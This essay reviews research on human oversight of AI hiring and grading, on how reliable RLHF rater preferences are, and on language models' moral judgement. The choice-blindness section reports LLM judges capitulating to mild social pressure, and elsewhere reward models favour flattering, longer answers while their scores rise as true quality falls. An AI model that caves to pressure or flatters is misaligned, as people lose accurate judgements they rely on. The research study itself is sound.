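Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both selective adherence and automation bias in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. In the first, 605 people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would have led people to follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but they did not.

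The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. It again found no automation bias, but people were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They did so to a similar degree whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

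The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the participants also differed from those in the earlier experiments, so their profession may explain the result instead.

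The other two experiments provide little support for selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched theirs. But somebody who prefers men will often agree with a model that prefers men, even without seeing its recommendations. The better test is whether prejudice affects decisions more when a model is present, and in this experiment it didn't. In the résumé experiment, people followed recommendations that contradicted racial stereotypes about as closely as ones that confirmed them, and their own beliefs about race and status made no difference.

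Only the second Dutch experiment, then, clearly found selective adherence. The effect may depend on how much people know or believe about a case beforehand, since the résumé readers had only a few lines about strangers of equal merit. The more general danger in these experiments is that reviewers add their own biases without correcting the machine's.

### A mark from a colleague or a machine

Neither the European nor the American experiment tested whether people would have followed a biased colleague as readily as a biased AI, so the results don't show whether the problem is specific to AI or applies to advice in general. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made this comparison with 1,339 teachers across Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*

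Each teacher saw a pupil's answers to an exercise in their own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 already attached. A list stated whether each of the five parts of the answer was correct. For half the teachers, four parts were right and the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one part was right and the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. Within each group, the team told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it fell from the fair one. Before anybody intervened, the error was three points. This is how much remained on average afterwards:

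| Original mark | Given by a colleague | Given by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected less of a harsh grading error when they thought an AI had made it than when they thought a colleague had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the remaining error was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger when teachers thought the error was an AI's. Without that adjustment, the difference was about 14%.

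For lenient marks, error did not differ significantly between the AI label and the colleague label. The label may still have had an effect, because the range of plausible effects runs from 0.63 points less error under the AI label to 0.41 points more, which includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a test that combined both scenarios, the label's effect did depend on whether the mark was harsh.

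The mark teachers were shown affected their decisions more than whether it was attributed to an AI or a colleague. They could have worked out the fair mark by counting, but on average between half and two thirds of the error remained after their review, whichever label the mark carried. The most error remained when the original mark was too lenient, perhaps because teachers dislike taking marks away from a pupil. Human review designed around automation bias would miss most of this problem, since it also occurs with marks attributed to a colleague.

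Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), says an AI's harshness is more persuasive because people read strictness in a machine as competence. In the harsh case, the statistical analysis attributes 73% of the label's effect to teachers' views of the grader's ability. But teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing a mark, so some may have rated it higher to justify leaving its mark alone. The explanation also fits poorly with another result in the paper: teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios, though by a smaller margin when it was harsh.

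The effect appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology. Megalokonomou calls it concerning that the teachers most likely to use AI in schools defer to it most. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, warning that the estimates for some of these groups overlap.

The study's answer key left out much of what teachers consider when they grade. At the end of the survey, teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home. One wrote about a girl from Egypt whose family would marry her off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. Three quarters of the comments that expressed reservations about AI grading concerned moral matters of this kind. A teacher who gives such a pupil a 4 for work worth a 2 would count in the experiment as having failed to correct the machine, though she may have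 judged that the pupil's future was more important than accuracy.

### When reviewers do better than the machine

In some settings people are fairer than the software. Unlike the experiments, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) concerns real vacancies on a recruitment platform. It compared recruiters who searched a database of CVs by hand, an AI that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. It reports that the recruiters' lists were fairer in terms of gender than those the AI produced alone, and that outcomes were fairer the more recruiters deliberated.

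This is weaker evidence that people can catch a machine's unfairness, because recruiters who search by hand have no recommendation to resist. Their advantage may shrink once they start from the AI's list. Recruiters may also search by hand for different kinds of jobs from those they leave to the matching system, so differences between the applicant pools could explain part of the advantage. The finding about deliberation is more useful for oversight, because it suggests that people who rush lose some of the advantage that justified involving them.

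There is also evidence that reviewers can correct advice they have already seen. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, cites child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. It also describes an experiment by its author and colleagues in which people failed to learn to disregard a poor algorithm, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. The teachers in Greece fell between these two groups, correcting part of every kind of error but seldom all of it.

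These mixed results give an employer little reason to assume that its own staff will catch a biased model. The article proposes testing each high-risk system in randomised trials, in which reviewers receive both good and bad advice, and keeping a system out of use if it shows biases that the reviewers can't prevent. To run such a trial in its own hiring process, a company would have to plant biased rankings among the real ones and also count how many fair rankings the recruiters overturned.

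## How reliable are the human judgements that models learn from?

If recruiters often miss unfairness in the lists they review, a company might do better to get the values right earlier, when raters' choices train the model. That only works if the choices express what the raters value. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe three assumptions behind RLHF: that raters have preferences about the answers, that the rating task captures those preferences, and that combining many raters' choices recovers the truth when they disagree. Most research is on better ways to combine the choices, but Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether the choices are preferences at all.

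### Genuine preferences, constructed preferences and non-attitudes

A genuine preference exists before anybody asks about it. It stays roughly the same from month to month and when the question is reworded, fits the person's other views, and predicts what they do. Someone who firmly believes that employers shouldn't penalise career breaks will say so in March and again in June, and will probably shortlist a candidate who has taken one.

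A constructed preference is one that people form on the spot, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Psychologists have found that people choose differently depending on whether they hear about a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate, even though the two are the same fact. A constructed preference still carries some information, because it shows what the person cares about when reminded of it, but the same person may answer differently on another day if reminded of something else.

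A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found little correlation on several issues. Many people seemed to have no stable view, and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The spread of answers changes a lot when a survey adds an "I don't know" option, which a rater who must choose between A and B doesn't have.

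### Asking the same rater twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 LLMs and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100.

PRISM happens to include cases where a rater scored the same answer from the same model to the same request more than once. In 44 of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as carelessness or confusion and one as a genuine view that had not yet settled. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye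 West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

These cases are weaker evidence about values than the totals suggest. Of the 25 non-attitudes, 18 concerned greetings and other pleasantries, and the other seven concerned factual questions. The sorting rule almost guaranteed this because it reserved the label for content on which nobody could plausibly hold a view. PRISM also showed people up to four answers at once, so the same greeting might score badly beside a better one. Only four of the 44 cases involved a contested value, and in all four Ghafouri and colleagues thought the rater had real considerations in mind but weighed them differently each time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) uses a better design for studying values. It asked the same people ten times in two weeks which patient should receive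 a scarce kidney, changing only the order of presentation, and warns that unstable answers could leave AI tools misaligned with the people they learned from.

PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues checked raters' consistency by comparing their scores on seven pairs of similar requests. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). But in four of the seven pairs, one request was worse than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 100 of the 240 differences counted as inconsistent were correct.

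A fairer figure is 16.7%, the share of answers that differed by more than 30 points in the three pairs that the team judged equivalent. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. However, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Raters as a group scored the first reactor request 15 points higher, so many of them may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

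### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also devised a measure that needs neither repeats nor matched pairs. They sorted the 150 requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random batches of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater scored a theme no more uniformly than a random batch, which they take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. A lower ratio suggests a more settled view.

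The raters with lower ratios scored requests 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the others. To test whether this would change the labels a company trains on, the team simulated panels of five raters and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

The appendix points to a smaller effect. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and panels of inconsistent raters changed 11. The headline figure of 18.7% seems to add these two separate comparisons. Using only consistent raters probably changes about one label in nine, which is still a lot if the labels determine what a chatbot refuses.

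It is also doubtful that the filter removes the worse raters. Li and colleagues wrote requests that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so a single theme can contain both. A rater who scores a mild question about self-harm 20 and a dangerous one 90 looks inconsistent because the scores are widely spread, while a rater who gives both 90 looks consistent. The filter may therefore favour people who object to a whole topic over people who draw distinctions within it, and a company that used it for quality control could make its model stricter without intending to. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves the trained model. They also found that age, politics, education and personality barely predicted a rater's ratio, so a company couldn't use those traits to screen for consistency when recruiting.

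### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their answer. The method comes from an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose between faces and then secretly swapped the choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed reasons for preferring faces they had rejected, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

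Wu had 50 online workers compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers each. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked the worker to justify it. For each worker, four of these ten pages showed the rejected answer instead. Workers noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers noticed none.

People who did not object to the swap had not necessarily adopted the other answer. When LLMs sorted the written reasons, with some manual checks, only 42 of the 200 drew on the swapped answer. Another 69 matched the answer the person had originally chosen, as if the person were still thinking of it, and 71 were too vague to match either. The page showed one answer without a label, so anyone who felt unsure had nothing to compare it with.

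Rating companies don't secretly swap choices as the experiment did. They record the first choice, and the experiment doesn't show that the first choice was wrong. It does show that a written justification is poor evidence that a rater meant a particular choice. A less prominent result may matter more for training. Participants agreed with the dataset's original raters on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give about 50%. People seem to hold moral opinions more firmly than opinions about unfamiliar chatbot text. In earlier experiments that reversed people's stated views on moral and political questions, participants caught between a third and a half of the reversals.

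### Choice blindness in LLM judges

LLM judges might be steadier than human ones, but some also accept false claims about which answer they chose. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between answers in 200 pairs and explain why, then sent a follow-up that calmly credited each model with the opposite choice. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. This is much better than the human result, but the models still had their earlier reasons in the conversation, while the people had no record to consult. When the models gave only a choice, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen and stayed close to zero in six. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

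Mild social pressure had a far larger effect. The follow-up described the model's choice correctly, but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across the thirteen models with clean data, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. Automatic scoring by an LLM judge never involves this kind of pressure, but a recruiter can apply it unintentionally by telling the model she thinks Ben belongs higher on the list. If the model then moves him up, that is very little evidence that he deserves it. Newer models may hold their position better, or may have learned to resist even good objections.

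### What bad labels do to the reward model

Wu then trained reward models on 160,800 published comparisons, after deliberately reversing some of the labels. In a small model, the margin (the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers) halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong. In a model over twenty times larger, it halved when 32.6% were wrong. Accuracy, the usual check, hardly changed. In the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

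The standard formula for turning scores into forecasts partly explains the smaller margin. If raters prefer one answer 90% of the time, the formula gives that answer a lead of 2.2 points. If 16% of the labels are then wrong at random, the recorded preference drops to about 77% and the correct lead to 1.2 points. The reward model becomes less confident, as it should, but still ranks the same answer first.

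Wu's other tests give better evidence of harm. With 30% of labels reversed at random, the small reward model switched its preference on 20% of test pairs. When the same number of reversals were concentrated on the closest pairs, it switched on 40%. Raters are also likely to waver on close pairs, and contested value judgements are often close. Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each request. As labels got worse, their picks beat a random choice by less and less, but the reward models' scores kept rising, so a company watching those scores would think training was going well.

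### Raters who disagree with one another

Raters would still disagree with one another even if each were perfectly consistent. In Li and colleagues' data, disagreement was greatest over requests of moderate to high harm, such as a question about which objects academic studies of self-harm mention most often. On average, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. But the raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when combinations of traits were included, compared with 27% for features of the request. Li and colleagues note that their design limits how much traits can explain, since most of the variation comes from the requests. Even so, a rater's background is a poor guide to the score they will give a particular request.

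Small average differences between demographic groups can still matter a great deal for particular content. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most groups considered unsafe some samples that the majority had labelled safe. A majority vote discards those views. Suppose a post mocks a religious group, and a fifth of all raters, mostly members of that group, find it hateful. If a company asks five raters at random, most of the five will call the post hateful only about 6% of the time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which concerns the line between hateful and merely offensive posts, cites earlier work arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong when the targeted group is a minority of the raters. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, concludes that majority votes typically default to a Western, white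 and male perspective.

Kirk and colleagues estimated how the choice of raters affects different groups. They took a sample of Americans broadly matched to the census, let 100 of them choose the best-rated model for everyone, and repeated this with different groups choosing. When all 100 were white, average satisfaction across the population looked slightly better, but people who weren't white were worse off than when a representative 100 chose. No model satisfied a majority, and the most popular one, shown alongside three others, was people's top choice 45% of the time. The models date from 2023 and all participants were English-speaking online workers, so the percentages will have changed, but an average can hide a minority's loss whichever models are compared.

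### A taste for agreeable answers

Lambert finds that raters like long answers and flattery, among other things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that they also like fluent answers that are wrong. In PRISM, people gave longer answers higher scores. They gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser degree, to answers that began by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, though such features explained only 6% of the variation. Research that Wu reviews indicates that training on approval can raise approval without making answers more correct.

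Noisy labels strengthen the bias towards longer answers. Scores from Wu's small reward model correlated with answer length at 0.16 when the labels were intact and at 0.29 when 30% were wrong. The model relied more on length because the noisy labels gave it less information about quality.

For value judgements, the penalty for refusing to give an opinion, or for disclaiming one, may be the more serious problem. Sometimes the most accurate reply to a moral question is that thoughtful people disagree, and a rater may mark that down as evasive. A model that learns from such ratings will tend to take a side, even without good grounds.

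### Faults in the values and faults in the measurement

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists scored the same chatbot replies very differently. Interviews showed that each was applying a coherent clinical philosophy. They differed over how much risk to tolerate and how directive a chatbot should be. This is a disagreement about values that no rating form would remove, and averaging the scores may produce a position that none of the three holds.

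A rater who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 reveals nothing about human values. Neither do raters who disagree because they read a criterion differently. For example, "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each will apply their own reading consistently, so asking them again won't expose the problem.

Constructed preferences fall in between. The recruiter may sincerely care about both fairness and experience but never have worked out how to trade them off, so the wording of the question determines how she weighs them. Raters also really do like confident answers, but it is a mistake to ask which answer they like and then treat the reply as a judgement of which is better.

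| Fault | Where it lies | Does asking the same rater again reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring without an opinion | Measurement | Yes |
| Reading a criterion differently | Measurement | No |
| A view that shifts with the wording | Both | Yes, if the wording changes |
| Liking confident or flattering answers | Both | No |
| Different priorities or tolerance of risk | Values | No |

### Better questions and expert raters

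Repeating some questions is a cheap way to find non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating job. When raters interpret a criterion differently, a company has to write clearer criteria, and the evidence on whether that produces agreement is mixed.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a structured rubric to rate how chatbots handled users at risk of suicide. Agreement among the clinicians was about 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. An LLM judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among human raters after psychologists and psychiatrists helped write specific criteria for replies to people with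 symptoms of psychosis.

The three psychiatrists also had a calibrated rubric, and they scored 360 replies on eight commonly used factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 and was lowest on suicide and self-harm. The studies use different agreement statistics, but that can't explain so large a gap. It more likely arose because raters using the first rubric judged conduct, such as whether the chatbot guided the user towards human care, while the psychiatrists rated broader qualities.

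*IndoNutriQA* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because the same three nutrition experts rated the same 50 answers on several criteria. Their agreement was 0.78 on whether an answer was factual and 0.16 on whether it was safe. They had the same expertise for both questions, but judging safety also required deciding how much risk is acceptable.

A detailed rubric can produce agreement among raters by settling value questions in advance. The raters then agree about whether an answer follows the rubric, and the rubric's author has made the value judgement. Outsiders can at least read and criticise the rubric, as they can a written constitution, but a high agreement score doesn't show that the author weighed the risks well.

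### More raters, modelled disagreement and deliberation

One defence of current practice is that inconsistencies average out with enough raters. Averaging 100 raters instead of 25 halves the random error, and Kirk and colleagues found that larger samples were less likely to choose a model that people liked less. But adding raters can't correct a taste they all share, and it makes the view of the group that the post mocks even less likely to prevail. That view prevailed 6% of the time with five raters and would almost never prevail with 100.

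A company could instead train a model to predict how opinions vary. *The Consensus Trap* describes "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the make-up of a simulated jury and sees how its verdict changes. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) predicts how opinion divides by modelling the perspectives of different demographic groups, and tests its predictions on survey questions, including one from Pakistan on which no answer had a clear majority. Li and colleagues found that fitting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of their harm scores, though the predictions still had considerable error.

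These methods preserve disagreement that a vote would erase, but they can also preserve noise. A personal model of the rater who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 would have little consistent judgement to capture. Background explained so little of the variation in harm scores that a juror simulated from demographics may be closer to a stereotype than to most members of the group. And even with a forecast that 60% of people would excuse the gap in Ben's employment, the recruiter still has to decide whether to excuse it.

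In theory, deliberation is the most promising remedy for constructed preferences. Raters who discuss a case, or who must write down their criteria before choosing, consider more of what is relevant and should depend less on the wording of the question. Wu recommends such methods but doesn't test them, and Kirk and colleagues note only that group deliberation may give different results from asking people individually. Discussion could also produce agreement because the most confident member wears the others down. To see whether a new view lasted, a company that tried deliberation would need to record each rater's judgement before the discussion and again some weeks later.

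## How good is the moral judgement of language models?

If raters' choices are often unstable, a company could let a language model make more of the value judgements itself. Whether that helps depends on how good the model's judgement is. Researchers have mainly measured this by asking readers to rate a model's moral advice, comparing its verdicts with those of most people, checking its reasoning against a list of points a good answer should cover, or testing whether its answers stay the same when only the wording changes. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

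### Ratings from readers

The simplest test is to ask people whether a model's answer or a person's answer is better, without telling them who wrote which. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain whether ten acts were wrong, ranging from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The team paired the best student answer on each act with the first answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Next, 286 American adults compared the two answers in each pair without knowing that a computer had written one of them.

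Participants in one study rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than students' answers, with no clear difference in compassion or bias. The margins were modest, and participants agreed with GPT-4's answer in about two more of the ten pairs, on average, than with the student's. When they were told that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants identified it more than half the time, and many of them cited its length and choice of words. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the advantage to style.

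In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared language models with an expert as well as with ordinary people. In their first study, 501 Americans rated explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of ordinary participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, GPT-4o's advice scored higher than Appiah's on almost every measure, including moral correctness and trustworthiness, but not on nuance. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which may explain part of its lead.

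Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that its advice would read like his. Their raters were 100 online workers, 69 MBA students at the Wharton business school, and a panel of 18 people with experience of ethical questions, made up of pastors, academics and a rabbi.

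The two sources scored about the same on a seven-point scale of usefulness. When raters had to choose between two replies, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time (59.6% for the online workers, 51.3% for the students and 55.5% for the experts). Only 11 experts made these comparisons, so the experts' true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

A larger experiment with 642 people shows how much such ratings depend on the name attached to the advice. One group read Appiah's and GPT-4's replies with their sources labelled and found GPT-4's more useful 46.8% of the time. Another group read the same replies without labels and found GPT-4's more useful 53.7% of the time. A third group saw only the dilemmas, and preferred the idea of AI advice in 27.4% of cases. The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% may overstate the effect of reading the advice, because the question changed from whom people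 would rather ask to which reply was more useful. On four of the dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its advice. In those cases, Appiah told the letter-writer plainly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract.

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a crowd worker who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer Appiah thought about for a long time. Terwiesch concedes in the same article that it is hard to separate good advice from persuasive delivery. The experts' ratings partly answer Marcus's objection, but there were few of them. None of the raters had to live with the outcome of the advice, either. These studies are good evidence that a 2023 model could write advice that reads like a respected columnist's, but much weaker evidence that following it would be wise.

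### Agreement with human labels

Researchers can also compare a model's labels with those of human annotators, who categorise texts or cases by hand. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts. The models had to mark which of five moral concerns each text expressed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Nearly 700 people had already labelled the same texts.

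The models usually ranked among the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4% of the moral content, while human annotators missed 52.7%. But the models raised more false alarms, marking a concern that wasn't there 16.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for people.

To calculate these rates, Skorski and Landowska needed a correct label for every text, but annotators often disagreed. They used a statistical model that estimates the most probable label, giving more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. They counted the language model under test as another annotator, so its own labels influenced the ones it was marked against. This influence was considerable for the news extracts, which had only about 1.3 human labels each. GPT-5 mini, a later but smaller model, ranked near the middle of the annotators on three of the five concerns, so newer models don't necessarily do better.

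This task is also closer to reading comprehension than to moral judgement. A model can recognise an appeal to loyalty in a tweet without judging whether anybody owed loyalty. Recognising such appeals helps a moderator find moralised arguments, but it doesn't help a recruiter assess Ben's employment gap.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three people gave a verdict and a reason for each of 500 short cases from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral questions. Seven models did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's verdict in 88% to 89% of cases.

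The models' reasons matched the annotators' less well. One part of the test presents a duty and an excuse, and asks whether the excuse is reasonable. In one case, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth claims not to have to because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators explained that the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while every model answered that the situation was morally wrong. Across this part of the test, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three leading commercial models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). The models also cited promise-keeping far less often than the annotators did, though it was the principle the annotators cited most.

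A person and a model may agree on one case for different reasons and then disagree on another. Suppose a recruiter and a model both decide not to mark Ben down for the gap in his employment. The recruiter's reason is that Ben had a duty to his dying parent, and the model's stated reason is that marking him down would harm him. If the next applicant has a gap because they spent two years travelling, the model's reason still applies but the recruiter's doesn't.

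However, much of the mismatch comes from people disagreeing with one another. Machidon and colleagues compared lists of principles by dividing the number of principles on both lists by the number on either. On cases of everyday wrongdoing, the average overlap was 0.42 between two annotators' lists and 0.35 between an annotator's and a model's. The commercial models' lists overlapped with each other by 0.69. The models' reasons therefore differ from people's only a little more than people's differ from each other's. But the commercial models, which come from three companies, closely resemble one another, so even a rival company's model is a doubtful second opinion.

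Agreeing with most annotators doesn't make a judgement right. In one case, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer for having sold him a nice truck. All three annotators thought this reasonable, but the commercial models did not. The scoring counts this as an error by the models, though many people would agree with them. Only five annotators took part in the whole study, and all had a broadly Central European background.

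### Reasoning

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to score the reasoning itself in *MoReBench*, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Professional philosophers wrote a rubric for each dilemma, usually with 10 to 30 weighted criteria, such as whether the answer lists everyone the decision affects. A model writes a free-form analysis, and an LLM judge decides whether it meets each criterion. Even the strongest models fell well short of full marks.

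Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that scoring models' free answers against the philosophers' criteria understates what models can do, because a good essay selects its points. They instead asked the models to write the criteria themselves for 100 of the cases, as the philosophers had. Lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria by weight, compared with 68.2% to 71.9% for the same models' free answers.

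Small models did almost as well, which makes the result harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, covered 86.2% of the criteria with its lists but only 53.5% with its free answers. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models possess most of the relevant moral knowledge. But a model that lists enough affected people, consequences and duties will touch on most of what a philosopher would raise, without having to decide which should prevail.

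Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only one side had raised, and found 5,748 in lists by eleven models and 2,542 in the philosophers' lists. But 2,559 of the models' points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as whether an answer connects its reasoning to its conclusion. Without that category, the models' lead falls from about 2.3 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. The two sides were level on consequences, harms and benefits. GPT-5.4 also helped to decide which points were unique, and its own lists had the largest lead, at more than 4 to 1. A point counted only if a separate measure of text similarity agreed, which limits any favouritism but doesn't rule it out.

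Finally, Zhu and Lazar revised the rubrics. MoReBench's instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the philosophers' criteria as too specific and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The table shows seven of these models.

| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
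|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (small) | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B (small) | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

Some of the original criteria were flawed because they bundled several requirements together or required an answer to make a point "honestly". But the rewritten criteria are more general and therefore easier to meet, so scores would have risen even if the originals had been fair. In a hard case, the specific point is sometimes the one that matters. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 3 4B also score nearly the same on the rewritten test. Scores did not rise steadily between model generations on either version, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below its predecessor while Claude Opus 4.6 scored well above the older Claude Sonnet 4.

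Nobody scored philosophers' free answers in the same way, so we can't tell from the scores of 71 and 89 whether the models reason better or worse than people. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge this, and they also accept that rubrics can't test whether an argument is logically valid or whether a recommendation follows from it. They have strong evidence that models can name the relevant considerations, but how well models weigh them is still largely untested.

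### Consistency

A reviewer whose answers depend on chance or on how a question is worded is hard to rely on, even if each answer sounds reasonable. The usual test is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports the answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022, two weeks after its release, when asked in several wordings whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others.

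*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* repeated each dilemma 1,000 times with two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini. Before answering, o1-mini works through a problem in steps.

| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Pull the lever, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Push the man, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
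| Push the man, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Someone who asked GPT-4o about the lever once would not know that the next person might get the opposite answer. The reasoning model was almost perfectly consistent about the lever, but its answers about the footbridge varied widely, so step-by-step reasoning did not make it more consistent in general. Two models from one company can also differ widely, so a hiring tool that an employer tested last year may apply different values after its supplier switches to a new model.

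Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of several models from 2024 in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, published in PNAS. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, which is a preference for doing nothing even when that leads to a worse result. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people did not. A recruiter who asked such a model "Should I overlook the gap in Ben's employment?" might get a no, and then another no to "Should I count the gap against him?" Comparing models before and after chatbot training suggested that this training caused both biases.

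Irrelevant details also affect models' moral judgements. Zhu and Lazar, who are generally optimistic about models, cite research in which incidental emotional context shifted these judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

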